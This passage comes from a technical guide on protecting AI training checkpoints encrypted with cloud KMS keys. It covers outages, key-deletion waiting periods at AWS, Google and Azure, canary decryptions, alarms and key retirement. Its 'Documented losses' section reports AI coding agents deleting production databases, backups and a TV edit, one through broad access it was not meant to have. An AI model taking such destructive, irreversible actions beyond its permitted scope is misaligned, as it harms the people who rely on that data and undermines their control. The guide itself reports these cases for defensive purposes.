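Capacity can run short too. When a power failure hit one of Google's three London zones in October 2026, workloads moved to the other two and filled them. Google Cloud (2026) admits that some customers could not fail over because of capacity constraints. *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (Google Cloud, 2026) lists neither Cloud KMS nor IAM among the products affected during the outage, so a job could have had full access to its keys but no machines to run on.

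### Ways to save and restart during an outage

Each of the usual remedies covers some of the occasions on which a run calls the KMS, and each has a price.

| Remedy | Can the job save? | Can it restart? | Exposure or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data keys fetched in advance | Yes, until they run out | Only if a copy of the last key survives the crash | A thief can take keys to checkpoints that don't exist yet |
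| One data key reused for a limited time | Yes, until it expires | Only if a copy survives the crash | One stolen key opens every checkpoint from that period |
| Replica key in another region | Yes, if the other region works | Yes, if the other region works | A thief has a second place from which to use the key |
| Public-key wrapping | Yes, without limit | No | The job may keep writing files that nobody can read |

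#### Fetching data keys in advance

The job requests several data keys while the KMS is working and keeps both the readable and the wrapped copy of each. It uses one pair for each save. It needs the readable copies because a wrapped key can't encrypt a checkpoint until the KMS unwraps it. To last through a six-hour outage, a job that saves every 33 minutes needs 11 spare keys, and one that saves every 2.23 hours, as Lablup's did, needs three.

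A thief who breaks into one training machine and finds a data key in its memory can open the entire checkpoint, if the thief can also copy the files from storage. Without the key, the thief would get only the small slice of the model that the machine already holds in readable form, because a large job spreads the model over thousands of GPUs. Keys fetched in advance would also open checkpoints that the job saves after the team has removed the thief, so the team should discard all spare keys after any break-in.

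#### Reusing a data key for a limited time

Caching means keeping a data key in memory and using it for more than one save. The time limit on a cached key has to match the outages the team wants to survive. If each key expires after six hours and the job requests a new one only then, the key lasts through a three-hour outage only half the time, because the outage begins at a random point in the key's life. If the job instead requests a new key every three hours, with the same six-hour limit, the newest key always has at least three hours left when an outage begins.

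A longer limit also delays the effect of disabling the KEK. If an administrator disables the KEK because of a suspected theft, anyone who already has a six-hour key can keep using that key. The job deletes its copy on schedule, but a thief's copy never expires, so the limit can only restrict which checkpoints the thief can open.

Caching helps with a restart only if the cache outlives the job. Restarting a synchronous job ends all its processes and erases any keys held in their memory. A separate small program can hold the latest checkpoint's data key on, say, three machines in different racks and give it to the new job after checking the job's identity. Those machines need stronger protection than the rest of the cluster, and the identity check must work while the key service is down.

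#### A replica key in another region

Some providers let customers keep a usable copy of a KEK in a second region. Such a copy would have helped in Oregon in August 2026, when other regions worked normally, but perhaps not in June 2025, when a single fault spread to many regions.

The job must be able to reach the second region without depending on the first. During the October outage, customers of Redshift, an AWS database service, could not run queries with certain credentials in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in N. Virginia. A job that gets its tokens from the failed region has the same weakness, wherever its keys are. The second region also needs a request limit high enough to handle all the restarts at once.

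#### Public-key wrapping

With public-key wrapping, the job can keep saving checkpoints through a KMS outage of any length. For each save, it generates a random data key, encrypts the checkpoint with it, wraps the data key under a public key that it downloaded earlier, stores the result and erases the unwrapped data key. A thief can't decrypt the checkpoints with the public key. The KMS normally holds the private key, so the job can't restart from those checkpoints until the service returns.

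Wrapping with a public key is dangerous because it continues without error after the private key is gone. With a symmetric KEK, the first save after someone schedules the key's destruction fails, which is inconvenient but reveals the problem. With a public key, a job that saves every 2.23 hours would write about 320 checkpoints without an error during a 30-day waiting period, and all of them would become unreadable on the last day. A restart from storage would reveal the problem sooner, but a run that recovers from its neighbors' memory may go for weeks without restarting from storage.

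The remedy is to test each save when the KMS is available. Before erasing the readable data key, the job asks the KMS to unwrap the stored copy and compares the two. What it should do next depends on the reply:

- If the keys match, the checkpoint's data key is recoverable and the job erases its readable copy.
- If there is no reply, or the KMS reports a temporary fault, the job carries on and repeats the test later using the stored copy. It can keep a hash of the data key for the comparison.
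- If the KMS replies that the private key is disabled, awaiting destruction or missing, or if the keys differ, the job raises an alarm at once.

A monitoring program that treats every failed request as an outage would miss a scheduled key destruction. Waiting is the right response to an outage, but if the key is scheduled for destruction, each day of waiting leaves less time to cancel.

### Save the running state before restarting anything

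The delay between losing a KEK and seeing the effect also gives the team a chance to recover. If someone destroys the KEK during a run, the stored checkpoints may be lost, but the running job still has the complete model and optimizer state in memory. Before restarting the job or replacing any healthy machine, the team should create a new KEK, save a fresh checkpoint under it and load that checkpoint on other machines. Similarly, an encrypted disk stays readable while it is attached, so the team can copy its contents elsewhere. Detaching the disk to investigate would remove the last working copy of its data key.

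Restarting, a common first response, would make the loss permanent. The on-call engineer's instructions should therefore begin with a check of the KEK's state and forbid restarts until someone has ruled out a disabled or destroyed key. The engineer has little time on a synchronous cluster the size of the one that trained Llama 3, because the next unexpected interruption is about three hours away on average.

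### The temptation to save unencrypted

When saves keep failing and the next crash could waste hours of work, the quickest fix is to switch off encryption until the KMS returns, but this puts a complete, readable copy of the model in storage. Deleting the file later may not remove every copy, because storage systems may already have copied it to other sites, snapshots and backups. Theft of the model is a worse outcome than losing GPU-hours, because the developer can't undo it by spending money.

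A safer emergency procedure is to encrypt first and wrap the key later. The job generates a data key itself, encrypts the checkpoint and keeps the unencrypted key in the memory of several machines with separate power supplies. When the KMS is available again, the job has it wrap the key, stores the wrapped copy beside the checkpoint files and erases the unencrypted copies. If all those machines fail before then, the team loses the checkpoints saved during the outage but still has every earlier one. Building this procedure into the checkpointing software removes the on-call engineer's reason to turn encryption off, so the software doesn't need a switch for it.

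## Choose and monitor the waiting period before a key is destroyed

The waiting period after a request to destroy a KEK protects a checkpoint only if somebody notices the mistake and cancels the request in time.

### The rules at three providers

Azure Key Vault stores keys in containers called vaults, and Microsoft calls its waiting period soft delete. A purge command ends the period early by destroying the key immediately, unless a separate setting called purge protection blocks it. The table compares the rules of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

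| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure Key Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest period | 7 days | 24 hours (zero for keys that accept only imported material) | 7 days, or none if someone purges the key |
| Default | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Longest period | 30 days | 120 days | 90 days |
| When the customer sets it | At each deletion request | When creating the key | When creating the vault |
| Who can cancel | Anyone with permission to cancel deletion | Anyone with permission to restore keys | Anyone with permission to recover keys |
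| After cancelling | Key is disabled | Key is disabled | Deletion is undone |
| Way to enforce a minimum | A condition in an access policy | An organization policy, for new keys only | Purge protection |

At AWS, the person who requests the deletion also chooses the waiting period. A careless or malicious administrator can choose 7 days, so a team shouldn't count on the default of 30. AWS's *Control access to key deletion* describes a policy condition that limits which waiting periods a request may specify. If the condition rejects anything below 30 days, every waiting period will be 30 days, since AWS allows nothing longer. AWS may delete the KEK up to 24 hours later than requested, and the KEK's details page shows the exact time.

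In Google Cloud KMS, customers choose the waiting period when they create a key and can't change it afterwards. The period applies to all later versions of the key, so rotating the key doesn't change it. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS release notes*, the default for new keys rose from 24 hours to 30 days in February 2024, and Google later extended the period for existing keys that had used the old default, unless their owners opted out. Keys whose owners opted out or deliberately chose 24 hours still have that period. The reference page for the destruction command, Google Cloud's *gcloud kms keys versions destroy*, still lists 24 hours for every key, so engineers should look up the setting of each KEK. If the period is too short, they have to create a new KEK with a longer one and wrap the data keys under it.

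Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* describes a policy that organizations can use to set a minimum waiting period of 7, 15, 30, 60, 90 or 120 days for new keys. Another policy requires someone to disable a key before anyone can schedule its destruction. If no user has permission to do both, destroying a key takes two people.

#### Purge protection

According to *purge protection enabled*, a page from the security company Trend Micro, Microsoft turned on soft delete for all vaults in February 2025 and no longer lets customers turn it off. Purge protection is still optional and off by default. Without it, a user with permission to both delete and purge keys could permanently destroy a key within seconds, even if the waiting period is set to 90 days.

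With purge protection on, nobody can shorten the waiting period. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* explains that nobody, including Microsoft, can switch the setting off again. The customer also can't change the length of the period later, so whether to turn on purge protection and how long to make the period both deserve thought before the first checkpoint.

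Purge protection is especially useful in Azure Managed HSM, Microsoft's service for customers who want their own HSMs. According to Microsoft, the role that lets a user recover a deleted key in this service also lets them purge it. A team therefore can't let an on-call engineer recover deleted keys without also letting them purge those keys, but purge protection blocks purging until the waiting period ends.

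#### Cancelling

Cancelling a key's deletion doesn't immediately get a training job running again. On AWS, someone has to enable the KEK first, as *Cancel key deletion* explains, and the same is true at Google. On Azure, recovering an entire vault restores its keys but not the role assignments that Azure removed with it, so a job that depended on those assignments can't use the keys until an administrator recreates the assignments.

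Administrators with full access to AWS KMS can both schedule and cancel deletions. It makes sense to let more people cancel deletions than schedule them, because an engineer who cancels by mistake only delays an intended destruction. The KEK stays disabled in the meantime, so nobody can decrypt anything with it.

According to AWS's *schedule_key_deletion*, when a KEK has replicas in other regions, the waiting period for the original, called the primary key, can't begin until the last replica is gone. Destroying the whole set therefore takes at least 14 days. The primary key is unusable throughout, so the team has more time to cancel the deletion but can't use the key to keep a run going.

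### Google's 45 days are not extra time

After the waiting period, the key material can remain in Google's systems for up to 45 days, but Google Cloud says the customer can't recover it during this time.

Google's 45-day limit is the longest it promises to take to erase every copy of a key that a customer wants destroyed. *Built-in transparency, automation, and interoperability for Cloud KMS* (Galiette and Shah, 2021) announced the limit as a reduction from 180 days. Google could erase the last copy much sooner, so a team that discovers the loss the day after a 30-day waiting period ends should plan as if the key no longer existed anywhere.

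After a key version is destroyed, a customer who kept a copy of its imported key material can import it again, provided that the version's record still exists. Google has let customers delete the records of destroyed keys since March 2026, but according to Google Cloud's *Delete Cloud KMS resources*, this excludes successfully imported versions, so customers can't delete the record that a re-import needs. The team should still act quickly, since Google warns that destroying a key can sometimes cause the resources encrypted under it to be permanently deleted.

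### What escapes the waiting period

A waiting period covers only a request to destroy a KEK through the KMS. Several other actions can make a checkpoint unreadable sooner:

- **Deleting imported key material.** At AWS, this takes effect at once, and so does expiry. AWS's *Delete imported key material* presents it as a quick way to halt the use of a KEK temporarily, which is true only if the customer has kept the bits. If a request doesn't specify which material to delete, AWS deletes the current one.
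- **Deleting a key in the HSM or external key manager behind the KMS.** The KMS can't hold back a deletion that happens in another system. AWS lists deletion from a customer's CloudHSM cluster (a group of HSMs that the customer administers) among the actions that make a KEK unusable. Recovery then depends on that system's own backups.
- **Deleting a dedicated HSM.** Google rents out dedicated HSM clusters, which it calls single-tenant instances. According to Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview*, deleting an instance irreversibly destroys every key created in it. This takes the approval of a quorum of the customer's administrators. Deleting the project that contains the instance also makes the keys unrecoverable, so Google recommends a lien, a lock that blocks the deletion of a project.
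- **Deleting the wrapped data keys.** To the storage system these are ordinary small files, and the KMS plays no part in their deletion. Only the storage system's own protections, such as keeping old versions of files, can bring them back.
- **Purging an Azure key without purge protection.** Destruction is immediate.

Google's dedicated HSMs can also become unavailable without a deletion request. Administrators have to refresh each instance at least every 730 days, or it is automatically disabled, so an archive that nobody touches for two years could become unreadable. Refreshing requires a quorum of administrators, each with a control key, and Google can't help a customer who has lost too many of those keys.

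### A waiting period helps only if someone notices

Suppose people read an archive at random times, on average once every 90 days, and the team has no monitoring. It learns about a scheduled destruction only when a read fails. The chance that nobody reads the archive during a waiting period of $W$ days is

$$P(\text{no read}) = e^{-W/90}$$

| Waiting period | Chance that nobody reads the archive in time |
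|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% |
| 7 days | 93% |
| 30 days | 72% |
| 90 days | 37% |
| 120 days | 26% |

Even Google's maximum waiting period leaves a 26% chance that the archive is lost before anyone tries to open it. Reducing the chance to 1% would take $90 \ln 100$, or about 414 days, which none of these providers offers.

Real archives probably do worse than the formula suggests. Teams read a project's checkpoints often while the project is active but rarely after it ends, which is also when somebody is most likely to clean up its keys. A failed read doesn't always lead to someone saving the key either, because a researcher who gets an error from an old checkpoint may assume that a permission has lapsed and move on.

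#### Canary decryption

The formula depends only on the ratio of the waiting period to the average time between reads, so reading more often helps as much as waiting longer and is much easier to arrange. A scheduled test called a canary decryption can decrypt a small known file under each KEK to check that the key still works. If the test runs daily, the team finds out within about a day that a key has stopped working, even if people rarely read the archive.

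A canary works like this:

1. The team encrypts a small file with its own data key, wraps that data key under the KEK and stores both.
2. Every day, a program sends the wrapped data key to the KMS, decrypts the file with the reply and compares the contents with a saved hash.
3. The program erases the readable data key. If it kept the key for the next test, the canary would go on succeeding after the KEK was gone.
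4. The program reports success to a monitoring system in a different account. If no report arrives for 26 hours, the monitoring system alerts the team.

The last step matters because a canary that only reports failures can't report that it has stopped running. Suppose each failed test has an independent 50% chance of alerting someone. After seven daily failures, the chance that nobody has been alerted is below 1%. But if the program has crashed, or its alerts go to the mailbox of someone who has left, nobody will be alerted however many days pass. An alert for missing reports detects a crash, but detecting an unread mailbox requires an occasional test alert that a person has to acknowledge.

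On AWS, one canary per KEK also detects missing imported key material, because the whole KEK becomes unusable if any of that material is missing. On Google Cloud, key versions can fail separately, and Cloud KMS always encrypts new data under the current primary version. A new canary therefore tests only that version, so the team should keep the old canary files after each rotation and continue testing them. If a KEK has replicas, each region needs its own test.

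A canary program has permission to decrypt, which makes it a target for thieves. On AWS, a key policy can restrict that permission to requests with a particular authenticated context. If only the canary file uses that context, a thief who takes over the program can't use it to unwrap a checkpoint's data key.

A successful canary proves that the KEK works, but a checkpoint's own wrapped data key may still be missing. The same program can check that each wrapped data key is at the location listed in the dependency record and that its hash matches. This check doesn't expose the data keys because it doesn't decrypt them.

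#### How long is long enough?

The waiting period has to cover the time until the next canary runs, the time until someone reads the alert and the time needed to reach someone who can cancel the deletion. With a daily canary, a four-day holiday and one more day to reach an administrator, the total is six days. A 7-day period leaves one day to spare, and a 30-day period leaves 24.

A 24-hour waiting period is too short for a daily canary. If someone schedules the destruction just after a test, the next test will run at about the time the key is destroyed. A KEK with this waiting period needs an hourly canary and an engineer on call at all hours. Replacing it with a KEK that has a longer period is usually simpler.

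### Two alarms

A team should also set up an alarm for the deletion request, which can warn the team before the next canary runs. A second alarm should report any attempt to use a KEK that is awaiting destruction, since an attempt shows that something still needs the key.

#### An alarm on the deletion request

AWS logs every request to schedule a key deletion. *Monitor and remediate scheduled deletion of AWS KMS keys* (Khanal and Pulipaka) provides a template that sends an email when this event is logged. The team must install the template in every region where it has KEKs, and the recipient has to click a confirmation link before alerts arrive.

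AWS also sends its own notification about deleted keys, which is easy to mistake for this alarm. According to *Monitor KMS keys with Amazon EventBridge*, AWS guarantees this event but sends it after the waiting period has ended and the KEK is gone. A team that relies on it will learn about a deletion too late to stop it.

Google Cloud's *Using Cloud Monitoring with Cloud KMS* explains how to set up an equivalent alert. But the alert resolves automatically while the key is still scheduled for destruction, and Google Cloud sends a second email to report that it has been resolved. Someone who sees both emails could reasonably conclude that a colleague has dealt with the problem. It is safer for the alert to open a task that stays open until a person has checked the state of the key.

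The alarm should also cover the exceptions to the waiting period. Powerpipe's *4.7 Ensure disabling or scheduled deletion of customer created CMKs is monitored*, a check from an AWS security benchmark, also covers disabling keys. Khanal and Pulipaka's template detects only scheduled deletions, so the team has to add the deletion of imported key material, which AWS also logs. On Azure, the team should keep the alarm outside the vault it monitors, because deleting a vault also deletes its subscriptions to Event Grid, Azure's notification service, and recovering the vault does not restore them.

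#### An alarm on attempted use

AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* describes an alarm that searches the logs for the error AWS returns when someone tries to use a key pending deletion. The alarm email doesn't identify the KEK or the operation, so the on-call engineer has to look them up in the log. The instructions for the alarm should include that search.

This alarm goes off only when someone tries to use the key, so for a rarely read archive it has the same weakness as having no monitoring. With reads every 90 days on average and a 30-day waiting period, there is a 72% chance that the alarm won't go off before the KEK is destroyed. The daily canary solves this too, because each failed test is an attempted use and sets off the alarm.

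The alarm misses two other cases. It can't detect a job that wraps data keys outside AWS with a downloaded public key. It also searches for the words "is pending deletion", so it misses failed requests to a KEK that is disabled but not pending deletion. A canary detects both, but in the first case it must use the KMS to unwrap a data key with the private key.

Setting an alarm for attempts to use a key takes an extra step at Google. Google automatically logs administrative actions such as scheduled destruction, but customers have to turn on separate logs, called Data Access logs, to record the use of keys.

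#### Responding to an alarm

The on-call engineer should cancel the destruction before investigating, because investigating first uses up the waiting period if the request was a mistake. If the request was intentional, the team can schedule the destruction again and loses only some time. An administrator then enables the KEK, runs the canary, and finds out who made the request and whether the same person or program also scheduled other keys for destruction.

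Khanal and Pulipaka's template can cancel deletions automatically. This protects an archive even when nobody reads the alert, but it also blocks every intended destruction until someone turns the automation off. It doesn't restore service, because the KEK remains disabled. Automatic cancellation suits KEKs that protect long-term archives, which a team should almost never destroy. An attacker with enough access could disable the automation first, so it is mainly a defense against accidents.

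### The case for a short waiting period

Sometimes a developer has to destroy a model quickly and prove it. A contract might require the developer to delete a customer's model by a certain date, or the developer might decide that a model is too dangerous to keep. The most urgent case is a theft of the encrypted files. While the KEK exists, a thief who has the files and the wrapped data key needs only access to the KEK to decrypt the model.

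Google suggests a lower minimum period where customers want timely crypto-shredding, which means making data unreadable by destroying its key. Galiette and Shah presented the adjustable period as a benefit for customers who need fast destruction and for those who want more protection against accidents.

Disabling the KEK or scheduling its destruction blocks new use at once, so a shorter waiting period doesn't stop a thief's requests any sooner. It does leave less time for someone to restore the KEK, such as an administrator, a thief with an administrator's login, or a developer acting under a court order. Restricting the permissions to cancel destruction and re-enable the key, and setting an alarm on both actions, reduces that risk while preserving the chance to correct a mistake.

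Disabling a key is reversible, however, so it can't prove that the model is gone. A developer who wants proof needs to destroy the KEK, and a shorter waiting period lets that happen sooner. Complete erasure can take longer. At Google, the last traces of a key may remain for 45 days after the waiting period, so cutting the period from 30 days to one only reduces the maximum total from 75 days to 46.

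Destroying one KEK also leaves other ways to recover the model. Someone may still have an unencrypted data key, a copy of the data key wrapped under another KEK, the original key material imported as the KEK, or an unencrypted copy of the weights on a machine that runs the model. If the KEK was in a customer's CloudHSM cluster, AWS does not remove the key material from the cluster's backups. Convincing proof of destruction has to account for every copy and route in the dependency record, and the provider's log entry for the deletion covers only one of them.

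A developer that needs both fast destruction and a safe archive can use separate KEKs, one with a short waiting period for models it may have to erase quickly and one with a long period for everything else. It has to choose the period before it creates the KEK at Google or the vault at Azure. An Azure vault for the first group could combine a 7-day period with purge protection, which guarantees a week to correct mistakes but prevents faster destruction. A Google key that accepts only imported material can have a period of zero, in which case one mistaken command destroys it at once. The developer should choose a period of zero only if it has kept the original key material or could tolerate losing every checkpoint under that key.

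## Retire keys without destroying archived checkpoints

A team can lose an archive if someone destroys a KEK in the belief that nothing needs it any more.

### How accidental crypto-shredding happens

The simplest way to lose archived checkpoints is to delete their keys during a clean-up. Keys accumulate as projects end, each one costs a small monthly fee, and security teams like to have fewer of them to protect. An administrator who sorts keys by recent activity will find the KEKs of old archives near the bottom, because people rarely read archives. Deleting one saves very little money and can make checkpoints that may have taken months to compute unreadable.

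AWS states that rotating a KEK neither re-encrypts any data nor changes the data keys it has already wrapped. A three-year-old checkpoint therefore still depends on three-year-old key material, however often the KEK has rotated since. Many people assume that rotation re-encrypts old data and so makes the old key useless, which makes clean-ups of old keys more dangerous.

When AWS generates and rotates the key material itself, the misunderstanding does little harm, because AWS keeps all the old material until someone deletes the whole KEK. It matters more at Google, where an administrator can destroy an old key version separately, and wherever a team rotates by creating a new KEK. A team that does this stops encrypting with the old KEK, so deleting it looks like the last step of the rotation. AWS's *Rotate keys manually* tells customers to keep the original KEK enabled so that they can still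 decrypt old data.

Expired imported key material is permanently lost only if the customer no longer has a copy of the original. A clean-up of the customer's own HSM could easily delete that copy, especially if the project has ended.

Many teams describe their cloud resources in files and use a program such as Terraform or Pulumi to create and delete resources to match. One command can then remove a whole project, including all its KEKs. Pulumi's *CryptoKey* (2026) warns that destroying a Google key this way deletes all its versions and makes the data encrypted under them irrecoverable. The key's name stays in the project, so someone glancing at the list of keys may not notice. The team can still cancel the destruction during Google's waiting period.

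Azure may allow no time to recover a key vault destroyed through Terraform. A contributor guide from HashiCorp, Terraform's developer, includes sample default settings that permanently purge a vault when Terraform destroys it. Purge protection blocks this. Teams can also keep archive KEKs in a separate setup that no project's teardown command covers, and turn on Pulumi's option to protect a resource from deletion.

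### Documented losses

AI agents have already run such commands by mistake. In February 2026, one deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, as its owner recounts in alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. The owner had changed computers and left behind Terraform's state file, which lists the resources Terraform manages, so Terraform began creating duplicates of existing resources. The owner told Claude Code, a coding agent, to delete the duplicates. The agent unpacked an archive containing the old state file, which listed the real platform, and ran the command that destroys everything listed in the file.

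The command deleted a database with two and a half years of coursework, along with all its automated snapshots. AWS found a snapshot that the owner could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The owner had combined two projects in one Terraform setup, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

If an AWS KEK had been on that list, it would have been safer at first, because AWS would have waited at least seven days before deleting it. After that, AWS would have had no copy to restore.

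In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS and all its backups in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent used an access token that was intended for a limited function but gave it broad permissions. An agent that never needs to destroy keys or delete imported key material should have no credentials that allow it to do either.

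Such accidents are fairly common. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by Cyera, which sells security software for AI agents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. In one, which resembles the loss of a training run, an agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

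The reports on DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and the television season describe deleted databases, backups and files, not destroyed encryption keys. There seems to be no public case of a developer losing model weights because someone destroyed a key. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a developer would have little reason to announce it.

### AWS's record of last use

AWS KMS now records the last cryptographic operation under every KEK (AWS, 2026). Customers can look up the operation's time, its type and the matching log entry. Before AWS announced this in April, they had to search the logs to find out when a KEK was last used, which is simple only for the past 90 days.

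AWS also added a policy condition, based on this record, that can block requests to disable a KEK or schedule its deletion if the KEK has been used within a chosen number of days. In *Now you can easily check the last use of AWS KMS keys*, nonPi (2026) tried to disable a recently used KEK under a 90-day rule, and AWS refused the request.

#### Testing the rule on an archive

The condition works well for KEKs that current projects use every day, but less well for KEKs that protect archives. Suppose a team last loaded a checkpoint on November 1, 2025, and has not used its KEK since. A sample AWS policy blocks deletion of keys used within the past 365 days, so it would probably allow this KEK to be deleted on December 6, 2026, 400 days after its last use.

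AWS began tracking key use on April 23, 2026 in most regions. If an older KEK has no recorded use, AWS counts the days without use from the start of tracking. On December 6 that count is only 227 days, so the rule still blocks the deletion.

This protection ends on April 24, 2027, when the count reaches 366. From then on, the 365-day rule will treat any KEK idle for more than 365 days as disposable, however valuable its checkpoints are. That will include every KEK that nobody has used since tracking began. A 90-day rule has treated such KEKs as disposable since July 23, 2026.

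Many KEKs that a team still needs will look this way. If people read an archive once every 400 days on average, the chance that nobody reads it in 365 days is $e^{-365/400}$, or about 40%, using the earlier formula for random reads.

A missing record is also easy to misread. nonPi looked up a KEK created in April 2025 and found only a note that there were no records since tracking began. AWS's sample script for finding unused keys lists every KEK with no recorded use, whatever threshold the user chooses, because it treats a missing date as infinitely old. In the last-usage column, it prints April 23, the date tracking began, with an asterisk. A footnote explains the asterisk, but anyone who copies the table without the footnote may take April 23 for the date of last use.

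#### Use that AWS does not record

AWS gives the example of an encrypted disk, which needs its KEK only when a machine attaches it. If the machine then runs for months or years, the KEK appears idle, but the disk will need it again after a restart. AWS therefore tells customers to check for dependent disks and snapshots before deleting any KEK, however long ago it was last used.

AWS's *Determine past usage of a KMS key* describes a similar gap for key pairs. AWS cannot detect the use of a public key outside its KMS, so a training run that wraps its data keys with a downloaded public key can depend on a KEK with no recorded activity. AWS also tracks each regional replica separately, so a team that checks only one may miss recent use of another.

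A daily canary decryption largely solves the problem for archives, because every successful test counts as a use of the KEK. Under a 365-day rule, nobody can disable or delete the KEK without first changing its policy. The last-use date no longer shows when people last read the archive, but it was a poor guide to the archive's value anyway.

AWS's sample rule also blocks disabling a KEK, which is a serious drawback. If a thief is using the KEK, the team may need to disable it within minutes, but each of the thief's successful requests restarts the count of days without use, so the team would have to edit the policy first. Applying the condition only to requests to schedule deletion is safer, since an administrator can quickly re-enable a KEK that someone disabled by mistake. In either form, the condition doesn't cover the deletion of imported key material.

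### A procedure for retiring a KEK

A KEK with no recent use is only a candidate for retirement. The team can retire it in five steps:

1. Find every checkpoint that depends on the KEK. The dependency records are the place to start, followed by a search of all storage for wrapped data keys that the records missed.
2. Re-wrap each data key under a new KEK and store the result beside the old wrapped copy. Keep both for now.
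3. Test-decrypt each checkpoint using only the new wrapped copy.
4. Disable the old KEK for longer than the longest interval between reads, and investigate every failed attempt to use it.
5. Schedule the destruction of the old KEK with a long waiting period. Delete the old wrapped copies and update the records once the KEK is gone.

#### Finding and re-wrapping

Logs can reveal checkpoints that are missing from the records. AWS logs each request for a new data key with its authenticated context, which may name the run or the file. Google Cloud can list resources that a key protects. Google warns that such checks can't guarantee that nobody needs the key, so the procedure needs further steps.

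Re-wrapping takes little work because the checkpoint files don't change. AWS's ReEncrypt request decrypts a data key under one KEK and encrypts it under another without revealing the data key to the caller. Lablup's 523 checkpoints, at about 1.3 TB each, total roughly 680 TB, but re-wrapping their data keys at AWS would take 523 requests and produce about 100 kilobytes of new wrapped keys. For encrypted disks, AWS lets customers copy a snapshot and choose a different KEK for the copy.

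AWS counts re-wrapping as a use of both KEKs. If the old KEK's 365-day rule also covers disabling, the team can't start step 4 for another year without changing the policy. This is another reason to leave disabling out of the rule.

Re-wrapping doesn't change the data key (answer in the forum thread *If No New DEKs are Created after CMK Rotation with MongoDB CSFLE*), so a new KEK doesn't help if a thief may already have the unencrypted data key. The team then has to decrypt the files and encrypt them again under a new data key. Even then, a thief who has the old data key and copied the old files can still read those copies.

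#### Testing the new copy

The test has to fail if the new wrapped copy of the data key is bad. Both wrapped copies are stored side by side, so a program could easily pick up the old one. The request should therefore name the new KEK, and the program should have no permission to use the old KEK. After unwrapping the data key, the program decrypts the files and compares their hashes with those in the dependency record.

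Reading 680 TB takes time, so a team might decrypt only part of each checkpoint and load a few in full. Since the old KEK still works at this stage, the team can also unwrap both copies of every data key and check that they match. The program doing this briefly holds the data keys of the whole archive, so it should run on a well-protected machine.

#### How long to keep the old KEK disabled

Disabling the KEK tests whether the team has found everything that still uses it. AWS's *GetKeyLastUsage* recommends disabling a key before deleting it and watching the logs for DisabledException errors, which indicate attempts to use a disabled key. If a process runs once a quarter, for example, Google Cloud advises keeping the key disabled until that process has completed successfully.

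By the same reasoning, an archive with a yearly audit needs a test longer than a year. Other archives have no regular schedule, so there is no longest interval between reads for the test to exceed. If the team has missed a checkpoint that people read at random, once every 400 days on average, a 400-day test has a 63% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance would take about 1,200 days ($400 \ln 20$).

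A team can shorten the wait by trying to load every checkpoint in its storage while the old KEK is disabled. This exposes any that it forgot to re-wrap. Only waiting can expose checkpoints the team doesn't know about, such as a copy in a former researcher's account. Attached disks may produce no errors during the test, so the team has to look for them separately.

A disabled KEK costs little to keep. The main reasons to destroy one are that a thief with enough access could re-enable it and that the developer may have to prove that data was erased. If neither applies, the team can stop at step 4 and leave the KEK disabled indefinitely.

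#### Rules that enforce the order

Google's policy requiring users to disable a key before destroying it can enforce part of this procedure. Splitting the two steps between two people requires custom roles, according to Google Cloud. The policy doesn't set a minimum time between the steps, so if the two people don't know about the procedure, one could disable the key in the morning and the other could schedule its destruction that afternoon.

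At AWS, the last-use condition can enforce the delay. A disabled KEK can't complete cryptographic operations, so the number of days since its last use keeps rising. If the rule blocks scheduling deletion only within 365 days of the last use, a team that re-wraps its last data key and disables the KEK on January 4, 2027 can't schedule deletion before January 5, 2028. A 30-day waiting period then follows. Anyone who can edit the KEK's policy can remove the rule, so it protects mainly against haste and mistakes.

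### Moving archives to post-quantum cryptography

In late 2026, many organizations are urgently replacing large numbers of keys as they move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The danger to archived checkpoints depends on how the team wrapped the data keys.

Data keys wrapped with public-key methods such as RSA are the most urgent to re-wrap, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to calculate an RSA private key from the public key. Someone who copies the encrypted files and the wrapped data key today could store them and decrypt them once such a machine exists. Re-wrapping reduces this risk only if the team also deletes every copy of the old wrapped key, including those in backups, before anyone steals one.

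This removes the safety margin of an ordinary retirement, in which the team can keep the old wrapped copies for years. If the team deletes the old copies and then finds that the new wrapping is faulty, the checkpoint is lost. A team in a hurry may skip the test decryption or destroy all its RSA keys by a fixed date, including keys for checkpoints it has not yet re-wrapped.

The team can re-wrap the data keys, test them and delete the old wrapped copies quickly, but keep the old private key disabled for as long as any other retired KEK. Destroying the private key sooner wouldn't protect stolen files, because an attacker with a quantum computer would calculate it from the public key and wouldn't need the copy in the KMS. If someone later finds a forgotten checkpoint, the team can re-enable the private key and open the checkpoint.

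An archive whose data keys are wrapped under a 256-bit KEK with AES, the standard symmetric cipher, doesn't need re-wrapping to protect it from quantum attacks. The best known general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, reduces the search for a 256-bit key from about $2^{256}$ steps to about $2^{128}$, which is still far out of reach. The team should mark these KEKs as exempt so that an order to replace all old keys doesn't include them.

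The connection to the KMS may still need an upgrade. When a job requests a data key, the KMS sends a readable copy over an encrypted connection, and many such connections have used public-key methods that a quantum computer could break. An attacker who recorded the traffic might one day recover the data key. An upgrade protects keys requested afterward, but keys already sent would remain at risk even if the KEK were destroyed.

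For archives now under RSA, the simplest replacement is usually a 256-bit AES KEK. Public-key wrapping lets a run save checkpoints during a KMS outage, but this doesn't matter for checkpoints that are already saved. The team would lose the ability to unwrap the data key outside AWS with a saved private key. If that was its backup, it needs a second copy of the data key, wrapped under an independent KEK, before it retires the RSA key.

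### Erasing a checkpoint on purpose

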